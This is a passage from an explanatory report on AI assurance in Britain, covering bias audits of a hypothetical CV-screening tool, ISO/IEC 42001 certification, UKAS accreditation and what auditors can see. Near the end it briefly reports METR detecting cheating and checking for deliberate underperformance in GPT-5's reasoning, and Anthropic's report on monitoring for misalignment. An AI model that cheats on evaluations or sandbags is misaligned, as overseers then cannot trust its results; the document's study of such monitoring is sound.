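American regulators did not intend the threshold to decide cases by itself. *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), explains that under the guidelines a smaller difference may amount to adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, described the rule as "a check". Her later article, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), argues that the lasting question about any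 screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the rule.

British law has no four-fifths rule. Under section 19 of the Equality Act, a claimant must show that a practice the employer applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic such as race or sex, including the claimant, at a "particular disadvantage". The Act sets no percentage for this, and the employer can then try to justify the practice as proportionate. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 could therefore lose, and one with a ratio of 0.75 could win by justifying its tool. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group, which helps applicants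 whom a tool has rejected for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

So in Britain the ratio of 0.80 would only be a starting point, and the employer would need the kind of evidence set out in its assurance case. The employer could not solve the problem by setting a lower cut-off for group B alone, because treating applicants differently because of race would probably be direct discrimination.

A comparison of two large groups can also hide a gap within them. Suppose the tool assesses 100 applicants from each of four groups and passes 50 white women, 30 white men, 50 black men and 30 black women. Men and women both have a 40% pass rate, as do black and white applicants, but black women pass at only 60% of the rate of white women. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". New York's bias-audit law requires figures for groups defined by both sex and race. But smaller groups have wider margins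 of error, so an assessor will often be unable to confirm these gaps.

### Unstable answers

The bias audit above assumes that the tool gives each applicant one fixed result. A tool built on a language model may score the same CV differently from one run to the next, because these models usually generate text with some randomness.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently current models answer 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly, four times each.

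Because passing the stricter test takes 16 correct answers, small error rates add up, and the result does not mean that the best models change their answers one time in seven. When the researchers required four correct answers to a single question, the same five models scored between 93.8% and 97.5%. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four, so it mostly failed the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between runs.

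An assessor can use the same method to test a CV-screening system. Running the same CV several times finds scores that vary, and making changes that ought not to matter, such as a new layout, finds errors that repetition would miss. The error rates do not apply to CV screening, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image.

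Repeated runs are particularly useful near the cut-off. If an applicant's score varies between 57 and 63 and the cut-off is 60, whether they pass depends partly on chance. A bias audit would not reveal this, because the tool could pass 40% of group A in every run but pass different people each time. The assessor could rerun every CV that scored close to 60 and report how many decisions changed.

Assessors currently have few agreed ways of reporting such results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* announces a new centre that will work on repeatable and comparable tests and on measuring their uncertainty. The centre, whose launch event is on 10 November 2026, is too new to have had much effect on assessors' work.

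### Silent updates and agents

A tool can also change after the audit without the employer knowing, and old test results do not automatically apply to a new model. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time they ran the final tests, the model had been retired and requests for it went to its successor. An employer whose software still requested the old model could have received answers from a model its auditor had never tested.

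Bogen recommends that auditors state which version of a system they examined. Readers can then tell whether an audit is out of date, if they can find out which version is now running. The employer can also ask the developer to keep the model fixed or give notice of changes, and can rerun a standard set of CVs after each change. It should compare the results for each group as well as the overall accuracy, since Kaye and Dixon point out that adjustments after release can make a model less fair.

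AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, are harder to test than tools that only produce a score. A hiring agent might search for candidates, write to them and book interviews. If each of ten steps goes right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole task goes right only about 82% of the time. Some errors, such as sending a rejection to the wrong person, are also hard to undo.

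An assessor cannot responsibly let an untested agent write to real applicants, so the first tests must use simulated email accounts and calendars, which may not behave like real ones. Kelly and colleagues excluded agents from their benchmark so that the results would reflect the models and not the tools around them. Excluding them makes sense when comparing models, but the employer is responsible for the model and the tools together.

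### Failures between components

A system can fail even when every part works as its maker intended. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) begin *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes partly to control software that went into service without adequate review and partly to pilots' lack of training to counter its errors. Since the 1960s, aerospace companies have used system integration audits, which examine how components work together. Davis and colleagues looked for the equivalent in AI.

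They identify three places where such failures arise, any of which could affect the CV-screening tool. The software that extracts text from a PDF might skip the right-hand column, so that the model never receives the applicant's qualifications. A performance test on plain text would not detect this. The tool might also work well but be poorly suited to how recruiters use it, for example if they contact only the people on the first page. Finally, one AI system might feed another. If a language model summarises each CV and a second model scores the summary, the first might leave out voluntary work that the second would have counted in the applicant's favour.

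AI audits that deal with integration seem to be rare and immature. Among 4,259 documents, Davis and colleagues found 58 on such audits. About two-thirds of those proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one, fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, and most of the audits had no independent auditor. The search mainly covered academic databases, so it may have missed commercial practice. It was run in November 2024, so it also missed the last two years of research.

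Even so, the gap is probably real, because the incentives favour testing one component at a time. A developer can test its own model whenever it likes, but an integration audit needs several companies to cooperate and share information. Davis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. Testing the answers of Anthropic's Claude would not have revealed the risk they describe at Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Claude without warning, disrupting more than 60 accounts.

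### Unsuitable metrics

An assessor can also measure the wrong thing. In a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon reviewed a limited sample of AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international bodies. Such tools include guidance and questionnaires as well as software. More than 38% of those reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised. The UK government has cited this figure as a warning about harmful metrics, but it does not show that 38% of all such tools are faulty, or that anyone came to harm.

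One of the three methods is the four-fifths rule, which has no legal basis outside American hiring, though programmers have built it into software for other uses. A British employer that bought such software might see a ratio of 0.82 marked as a pass and wrongly conclude that it had met the Equality Act. The rule also does not account for the quality of the candidates. A developer could raise the ratio by passing some members of group B at random, without making the tool any better at recognising good candidates.

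The other two, SHAP and LIME, are methods that explain a model's decisions by estimating how much each feature of an input, such as years of experience, contributed to the result. These estimates can mislead people, and even an accurate one would not show whether the decision was fair. For example, years of experience might contribute most to every score while the tool still marked down women who had taken time off to raise children. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, warns that a board which approves an AI system because its explanations look good has not necessarily approved the decisions the system will make.

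An official recommendation does not guarantee that a method is sound. According to IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Kaye and Dixon found 15 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI that used or referred to one of the three methods. The head of the OECD's work on AI governance agreed with the concerns but said the organisation could not vet every tool it listed. DSIT similarly warns in its portfolio that including a case study is not an endorsement.

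### Harms before deployment

Every technique described so far concerns what a system does to people once it exists. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, argue that this leaves out "hidden" harms from making the system. A system could pass every audit in this section and be labelled "ethical" even if making it caused such harms. AI chips need minerals such as cobalt, and more than 70% of the world's cobalt is mined in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where by one estimate over 40,000 of the workers are children. Companies also send data labelling to low-income countries, train models on writers' and artists' work without permission, and use large amounts of energy.

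These harms are not unique to AI. Laptops also contain cobalt, and supply chains already have their own forms of assurance. Thomas and colleagues accept this but still want AI assurance to cover these harms. They want it to build on the impact assessments, audits and certificates that other industries use for their supply chains, and to add what is specific to AI, such as the energy used to train a model. They concede that these methods are immature or poorly applied for the early stages of AI development.

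Their argument is stronger against broad labels than against narrow audits. Knowing how to measure pass rates doesn't qualify someone to inspect a mine, and an employer buying CV-screening software is unlikely to be able to trace the cobalt in a data centre. But nobody should call a tool ethical on the basis of an audit that covered only bias.

### The case for narrow audits

Although a narrow audit leaves a lot out, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues for a precise and narrow scope because it makes the quality of audits easier to measure and compare. If two firms audit the same version of the CV-screening tool for differences in pass rates and reach different answers, at least one has made a mistake or a questionable choice, and someone can find out which. If both had assessed whether the tool was "responsible", they could disagree without either being clearly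 wrong.

Narrow findings are also easier to act on, since a company or regulator can decide in advance what to do about a bad result. Bogen ranks assessments from exploratory, where the assessor looks for any possible harm, to specific, where the assessor tests for one harm against a defined measure. Specific tests can be highly effective at prompting action, but exploratory work is better at finding problems that nobody expected. Bogen warns against pursuing specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry. For example, the New York law explicitly required only a comparison of results between groups, but the criteria add governance and risk assessment because numbers alone can miss important forms of bias.

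The employer could sensibly start with a broad risk assessment and use it to choose a few narrow audits. If it learned that recruiters rarely look past the first page of candidates, it could commission an audit of who appears there. The audit report should name the version of the tool, the cut-off score and the groups compared. It should also list what the auditor did not examine, including the interviews that follow and the working conditions of the people who labelled the training data.

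## Standards, certificates and the bodies that check the certifiers

The best-known certificate in AI covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. This is less specific than a narrow audit, from which an employer can learn how one version of its CV-screening tool treats two groups of applicants. To get the certificate, an organisation has to satisfy an independent certification body that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023.

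### How committees write an AI standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main international AI standards. The members of their joint AI committee, SC 42, are national standards bodies, one for each country. The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the UK.

The national bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, mostly from technology companies, consultancies, universities and governments. ISO does not pay them, so employers that can spare staff for years of meetings tend to have more influence than charities or small firms. People rejected by a CV-screening tool would be represented only if a consumer or civil-society group sent someone.

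Once the experts agree on a draft, the national bodies vote on it. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process is slow even for a familiar subject. The revised draft of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, went out for a 12-week ballot in August 2025, and DNV's *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released* (2025) gave the likely publication date as October or November 2026.

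BSI runs the committee that decides how the UK votes on AI standards, invites public comments on drafts and sells the finished documents. A separate company in the same group, BSI Assurance UK, certifies organisations against the standards. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute launched in 2022 with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, helps people find and understand AI standards and take part in writing them. It offers a searchable database, training and events, but does not certify anyone.

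Organisations can be certified to some AI standards but not others. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements that an auditor can check, with ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, which only give guidance. A company that claims to be "certified to ISO/IEC 42005" is therefore either mistaken or trying to mislead its customers.

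### What the organisation must have in place

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. The developer of the CV-screening tool would have to work through them roughly as follows:

1. **Context.** It decides which of its activities the management system will cover and whether it is acting as a developer, provider or user of AI.
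2. **Leadership.** Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. **Planning.** Staff assess the risks, assess how the tool could affect individuals and society, set objectives and choose controls.
4. **Support.** The company provides trained people, other resources and documentation.
5. **Operation.** Staff carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when circumstances change.
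6. **Evaluation.** The company monitors results, audits itself and reports to senior managers.
7. **Improvement.** Staff correct failures and deal with their causes.

An annex to the standard lists controls that the developer can choose from, so two certified companies can have different controls. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for making applications of language models accountable, groups the controls under policy, roles, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, transparency and relationships with other companies. The developer records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including or leaving out each control.

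Companies with other certificates can reuse much of their existing work when they apply ISO/IEC 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, applied the standard while introducing an AI assistant for its staff. The company began by mapping the new requirements onto its existing management systems, especially the one for information security. However, security teams mostly look for threats to their own organisation, so a CV-screening company that started from the same place could protect CVs well against leaks but give little thought to qualified women whom its software rejects.

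### From application to certificate

Two further standards set the rules for the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, has reproduced many of the clauses in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

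The developer first applies to a certification body and proposes a scope. The body checks that the scope includes all the significant processes and risks, selects a team with the right skills and calculates how long the audit should take. The two sides agree the dates in advance, and the developer can object to a particular auditor.

In stage 1, the auditors read the documents to understand how the developer designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. They report any problems that could cause it to fail, and the developer can fix them before stage 2.

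In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff follow the documents by interviewing them, watching them work and examining a sample of records. If the developer's policy requires a bias test before every release, for example, an auditor could pick three releases and ask for the results. The auditors must also judge whether the management system is effective and whether the developer has met its own objectives.

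Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. They may not suggest a solution, because they would then be checking their own advice at the next audit. The developer must correct a major nonconformity before it can get a certificate, but for a minor one it only needs a plan that the certification body accepts. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

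The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes but not necessarily the whole management system. They carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. The certification body can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

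The developer has to report changes that could affect its management system, such as new owners or a reorganisation. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 do not include a new version of an AI model. A developer could therefore replace the language model in its CV-screening tool and reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the change, even though the old test results might no longer apply.

### What the certificate contains

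A buyer learns little from a certificate such as the one that the certification body LL-C issued to Auditdata, a Danish company. LL-C's *Certificate No. 450027* (2026) gives the name of the standard, the dates and a short description of the scope, which is the use of AI to support software development, the operation and improvement of products, consulting services and internal processes. The auditors finished their visit on 2 April 2026, LL-C made its decision a week later, and the certificate expires in April 2029.

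The certificate refers to version 2 of Auditdata's statement of applicability, which a buyer would need to see to learn which controls the company chose. It does not list any AI systems or test results. It includes the sentence "This certificate does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services." ISO/IEC 42006 requires such a notice, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

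A buyer can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers. The audit report is confidential unless the developer agrees to release it, so a buyer that wants to know about nonconformities has to ask the developer.

### Could the maker of a discriminatory tool be certified?

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate attests that an organisation has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". A developer could still obtain a certificate if its CV-screening tool passed 30% of men and 21% of women and nobody could justify the gap.

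The developer might even have measured the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess risks but does not set a maximum difference in pass rates. Its managers could record both pass rates, decide that employers are responsible for choosing a fair cut-off score, and accept the risk. An auditor could challenge their reasoning but could not cite a clause that forbids a gap of nine percentage points.

The auditors might also never examine the CV-screening tool. If the developer has 40 AI systems and the auditors check the records of five at random, they have a one-in-eight chance of choosing the tool. If they choose another five at random on each of two surveillance visits, the chance that they examine it at least once is about one in three (1 − 0.875³ = 0.33). Good auditors would concentrate on the riskiest systems, which would make them more likely to examine it. A developer could also promote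 the tool by mentioning a certificate that covers only the developer's internal use of AI.

Finally, the discrimination could arise after the sale. The developer might have tested the tool on applicants for office jobs, while the employer uses it for warehouse jobs and sets a higher cut-off. The developer's auditors would have no reason to visit the employer.

Certification would make some kinds of negligence harder to sustain. If several applicants had complained of sex discrimination and the developer had ignored them, the auditors should find out, because they have to review how the developer handles complaints. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to the responsible part of the management system. A developer that had never considered the effects on women would struggle to defend its impact assessment. But these checks depend on someone having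 noticed the harm, and rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated anyone else.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not establish that a company complies with the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". A British developer that sells to the EU gets no automatic presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, because that presumption will come from European standards that are still in draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a company with ISO/IEC 42001 in place will have done much of the work needed to meet those standards.

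Organisations that promote the certificates sometimes overstate what they show. In its announcement of the first British accreditation, UKAS describes the standard as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned" with good practice. A management system can make these outcomes more likely but cannot ensure them. An employer that read only the announcement could easily mistake a certificate for the result of a product test.

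### Who checks the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers need a reason to trust the certification body. In the UK, they can look for accreditation by UKAS, which assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. UKAS examines each body's procedures and sends assessors to watch its auditors at work, in what it calls a witnessed assessment.

Many of the rules concern independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment", or outsource the certification audit. It can teach public courses if the material is generic, and it can check whether a client is ready for an audit. The difference between permitted help and consultancy can be small in practice. LRQA, one of the accredited bodies,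 offers training and "gap analysis" as well as certification. A gap analysis could list the requirements a client has not met, but explaining how to meet them would be consultancy.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires an auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of training that covers auditing. The leader of the audit team should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the standard was published in 2025, so audits of information-security management can count instead for up to two years after that. These requirements seem reasonable for checking a management system, but meeting them would not show that an auditor could design a bias test or find a fault in a model.

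ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Until then, certification bodies sold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without an agreed international standard for the competence of the people issuing them.

The government appoints UKAS through a memorandum of understanding with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but UKAS is independent of government. It belongs to an international arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work after peer review, so a certificate from a UKAS-accredited body should also be accepted abroad. Accreditation can fail. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised the rigour of UKAS's assessments of bodies that certified building products.

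### The UKAS pilot and the first accreditations

UKAS first asked certification bodies to register their interest by the end of March 2024. It also asked how many clients they had for ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests it expected some of them to be issuing certificates already. By September 2025, seven bodies were close to finishing the UKAS pilot and twelve more were applying. UKAS was watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

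BSI was the first to receive accreditation from UKAS, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). It already had accreditation from the Dutch national body, and it added a third, from the American body ANAB, in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). TÜV NORD, a German group, received its British and Dutch accreditations at a ceremony in January 2026. The British certification body ISOQAR followed, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation. UKAS has since ended the pilot and handles applications through its usual operations team.

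UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI divides BSI's ISO 9001 work by industry and excludes some activities, such as generating nuclear power. For AI, the schedule lists only four roles a client might have: developer, provider, user and producer. An employer can't tell from it whether BSI has auditors who understand recruitment software. ISO/IEC 42006 requires BSI to select a team that does, but the employer has to rely on BSI and UKAS to ensure this happens.

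Nobody knows exactly how many organisations have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The training company NovelVista estimates in *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) that about 350 had one worldwide by mid-2026, but acknowledges that no official global register exists. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 early in the year. Both companies profit from interest in the standard, and their figures may come from the same incomplete lists. There does not seem to be a reliable figure for the UK.

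Even if the true number is several times higher, certificates are rare compared with claims to follow the standard. In a survey BSI published in October 2025, 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with it. "Aligned" has no fixed meaning, and an organisation can use the word without being audited.

### Certificates from unaccredited bodies

An unaccredited body can lawfully sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the UK, and they do not become void when an accredited competitor appears. UKAS is not a regulator, so it cannot stop the sale. The certificates are worth less to a careful buyer because nobody has checked whether the issuer is competent or whether it also advised the client. A customer may refuse them, and ISO leaves them out of its annual count of certificates, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021).

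BSI, which has a commercial interest in the matter, has warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. An unaccredited certificate may still represent good work, since BSI's own auditors were probably about as good just before UKAS accredited BSI as just after. But an outsider cannot easily tell a careful unaccredited body from one that will certify anybody who pays.

Buyers also shouldn't reject a certificate just because it lacks the UKAS symbol, since the issuer may have accreditation from another country. They can search for the certificate in UKAS's CertCheck or the international database IAF CertSearch. They should also read its scope, because accreditation doesn't help if the certificate covers the wrong part of the company.

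### People, processes or firms

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers only one kind of assurance work. An employer that wants a bias audit of its CV-screening tool still has to choose an auditor. The three options in the 2025 roadmap (certifying people, certifying procedures and accrediting firms) would each help with that choice in a different way.

The UK government argued that certifying people had the greatest potential in the near term. Certification would let firms show that their staff are qualified, and aspiring auditors would know which training was worth taking. Professional bodies also wanted it, and BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The government had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for cyber security professionals. The government acknowledged that the courses and qualifications a profession needs barely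 exist, and thought it too early to create a regulator for AI assurance professionals.

The main benefit of certifying a procedure would be comparable results, because two firms with the same certified bias audit should measure the same thing. The government gives BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service as an example of what could be certified. BSI uses it to test a client's algorithms, models and data, so it would examine the CV-screening tool's behaviour much more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and could reveal the gap between men and women. The service draws on ISO/IEC TR 24027 to measure bias, but that document is a technical report, which gives information and does not set requirements. Someone would have to turn it into requirements before BSI or anyone else could be certified against it.

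The government rejected this route for now because assurance firms combine procedures differently for each client, and best practice is still changing. It also worried about cost. Certifying cyber-security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took an average of six months to a year, according to a 2021 survey, and many companies found it too expensive.

In principle, the employer would benefit most if UKAS accredited AI assurance firms, since it would examine a firm's staff and methods together. But these firms do such different work, from reviewing policies to testing models, that UKAS would struggle to write one set of requirements for all of them. The government suggested that the firms might first obtain certificates for their own management systems. Those would show that a firm was well organised, but not whether its bias audits were any good.

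When the roadmap came out, individuals could not get an accredited certificate. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a training and certification company, to certify people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001 management systems (PECB, 2026). The employer can now find someone with an accredited certificate, but the certificate shows that the person can audit how a company manages AI, not that they can test a tool.

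The government gave no reason for leaving AI products out of the roadmap, and said only that its approach would complement a product scheme "should a regime emerge". It may have been because certifying a product such as the CV-screening tool would require an agreed limit on the gap between men and women, and the result would hold only for a particular version, cut-off and pool of applicants. Methods for assessing individual AI applications exist, such as the catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). But an assessor can follow a catalogue of questions without any agreement on which answers count as a pass.

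Certifying the auditor, the audit procedure or the firm instead of the product would make the employer more likely to learn the truth about its tool, but it would not stop anyone selling a tool that had failed the audit.

### The end of AI Management Essentials

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be too expensive for a small company, and the standard too complicated. In November 2024, DSIT proposed a simpler first step, a self-assessment called AI Management Essentials. It would have a questionnaire, a rating for each section and a list of recommended improvements. The first question in the draft was whether the company kept a record of the AI systems it developed and used. Like the standard, the tool covered the company's management of AI, not its products.

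DSIT considered requiring companies that sell AI to the government to complete the AI Management Essentials tool, but abandoned the plan in February 2026. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (DSIT, 2026) reports that the consultation drew 65 responses and that the vast majority of respondents considered the tool valuable. Most also agreed that a procurement requirement would encourage good practice, though it could put small companies at a disadvantage.

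The main problem was that DSIT had written one questionnaire for organisations of every size and role. Some small companies could not follow the technical language. Companies that bought their AI often could not answer questions about training data or bias because they could not see the supplier's work. Respondents also pointed out that if government contracts depended on the answers, someone would have to check them. That would turn the self-assessment into an audit, with much of the cost it was meant to avoid.

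DSIT decided not to publish the tool and instead to prepare simpler guidance for small and medium-sized companies that use AI. Five months later the government abolished DSIT. Dropping the questionnaire was defensible, because a supplier could have won contracts with answers that nobody verified. But it also removed the only official proposal for a basic level of AI management that a company could reach without paying a certification body.

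### Should certification wait for better standards?

The government's best argument for waiting is that buyers would take a certificate as a sign that the difficult questions had been settled, when assessors still disagree about which outcome a bias audit should measure and how large a gap matters. If the UK certified one procedure now, firms might also keep using it after researchers had found a better one, because switching would mean paying for certification again.

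The argument against waiting is that companies already sell audits and certificates, and a buyer who is offered no official mark will often settle for an unofficial one. Standards also improve through use. ISOQAR took part in the UKAS pilot while UKAS was still working out how to assess certification bodies, and both learned more than they could have from a draft. There is also no natural point at which to stop waiting, since ISO is still revising its quality-management standard almost 40 years after first publishing it.

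Auditors could use some existing standards in the meantime. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes Esther Mallowah, the accountancy body's head of technology policy, who argues that auditors can already apply ISAE 3000 to AI. This international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts covers independence, evidence and reporting, but the auditor has to find the criteria for judging an AI system elsewhere. Mallowah accepts that people disagree about whether the standard is sufficient.

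Certifying people first does not avoid the problem, because a qualified auditor also needs a standard to check the tool against. The case for waiting is strong for a mark that certifies an AI product as fair or safe, since the UK has no agreed test for either, but weaker for standards that cover narrow procedures. A standard could specify how to count applicants, calculate pass rates for men and women, and report the margin of error and the version tested, without setting a limit on the gap between the pass rates. Employers could then compare audits from different firms while regulators and courts continued to argue about the limit.

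## What assessors may see, and who pays them

An employer can learn something from comparing bias audits only if the assessors saw enough of the tool to find a problem and had no strong reason to keep quiet about it. In Britain, often neither condition is guaranteed. Developers and deployers decide what to show assessors, and the company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor.

### What each level of access can support

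The UK government's 2025 roadmap lists what an assessor may need: the requirements that define the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents on how the company manages it. Few assessments need all of these. With the least access, an assessor can only read documents. An assessor with query access can also send inputs to the system and record the outputs. Full, or "white box", access extends to the system's inner workings.

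For the CV-screening tool, each kind of access would support different claims:

| What the assessor sees | A claim this can support | A claim this cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The developer's policy requires a bias test before each release | The tool treats men and women alike |
| Answers to the assessor's own queries | On the CVs tested, changing a man's name to a woman's did not change the score | Women who really applied passed as often as men |
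| The employer's records of applicants | 30% of men and 21% of women passed this year | The gap came from the data used to train the tool |
| Code, training data and parameters | The tool learned from appraisals that rated women lower | Recruiters catch wrongful rejections |

An assessor with only documents can check whether the developer's policies are complete and spot a badly designed test from the developer's account of it. But the assessor has to trust the reported results and cannot know whether the developer left out worse ones. Questioning staff helps. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, used written answers and staff interviews as well as internal documents for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

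Query access lets the assessor collect its own results, but the assessor will miss faults that its test CVs do not trigger. Suppose the tool marks down graduates of one women's college, and 1 CV in 2,000 mentions that college. A random sample of 3,000 CVs has a 22% chance of including no such CV (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.22), and the one or two in a typical sample would look like ordinary low scores. The assessor also has to trust that its queries reach the version that customers use.

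With white-box access, the assessor could search the training data for the college directly, or use software to find the small changes to a CV that move its score the most. But a large language model has billions of parameters, and researchers can interpret only a small part of what they do. A developer that builds its tool on another company's model may not have that model's parameters to show. The employer holds the records of real applicants, so a thorough audit might need consent from the employer, the developer and the company that made the model.

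Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors can learn more by reading it than from the answers alone. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, although METR was relying on OpenAI's own account on those points.

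### Why companies refuse, and how enclaves could help

The UK government suggests several reasons why companies withhold information from assessors. Some want to protect commercial secrets such as training data, some put delivering their product first, and some do not realise that their systems carry risks. Companies that do not know what the assessor needs may fear sharing too much and weakening their own security. Others have no organised records to share. Guidelines could help with the last two problems but would not protect trade secrets. The Consortium is due to map what assessors need for each type of service.

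For secrets, the roadmap mentions secure enclaves, which the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted for evaluating AI. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs programs without letting anyone outside it, including the computer's owner, read their data. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on a test program and on which results may leave the enclave.
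2. The developer loads its model in encrypted form and the assessor loads its test questions. Neither can read the other's material.
3. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it is running, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped it.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

With an enclave, the developer of the CV-screening tool would not have to hand over a copy, and the assessor could hide its test CVs from the developer, which might otherwise tune the tool to pass. The enclave would not prove that the developer had loaded the model it sells. To check that, the assessor would need a digital fingerprint of the loaded model and a way to compare it with the model in service. Enclaves also suit specific tests better than open-ended investigation, because the two sides must agree on the program beforehand and investigators often don't know what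 to look for until they see something odd.

Less technical arrangements can also protect secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditors would need some assurance that the summaries are reliable.

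### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this. It covers "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
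- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company as a whole.
- At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- At AAL-4, auditors would be able to rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. If they are right, even the best audit of a leading AI company could not rule out that the company had deceived its auditors about something important.

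A CV-screening tool probably doesn't need an audit designed to defeat elaborate deception, but its customers would benefit from the same kind of label. An employer could give a bias audit little weight if the report said that the developer supplied all the data and the auditor ran no tests.

### How access changed a judgement about Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic prepared an internal report on the risks from its models and published a redacted version. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would probably contain catastrophic harm from several forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards it describes include automated monitoring of how people and models use AI inside the company.

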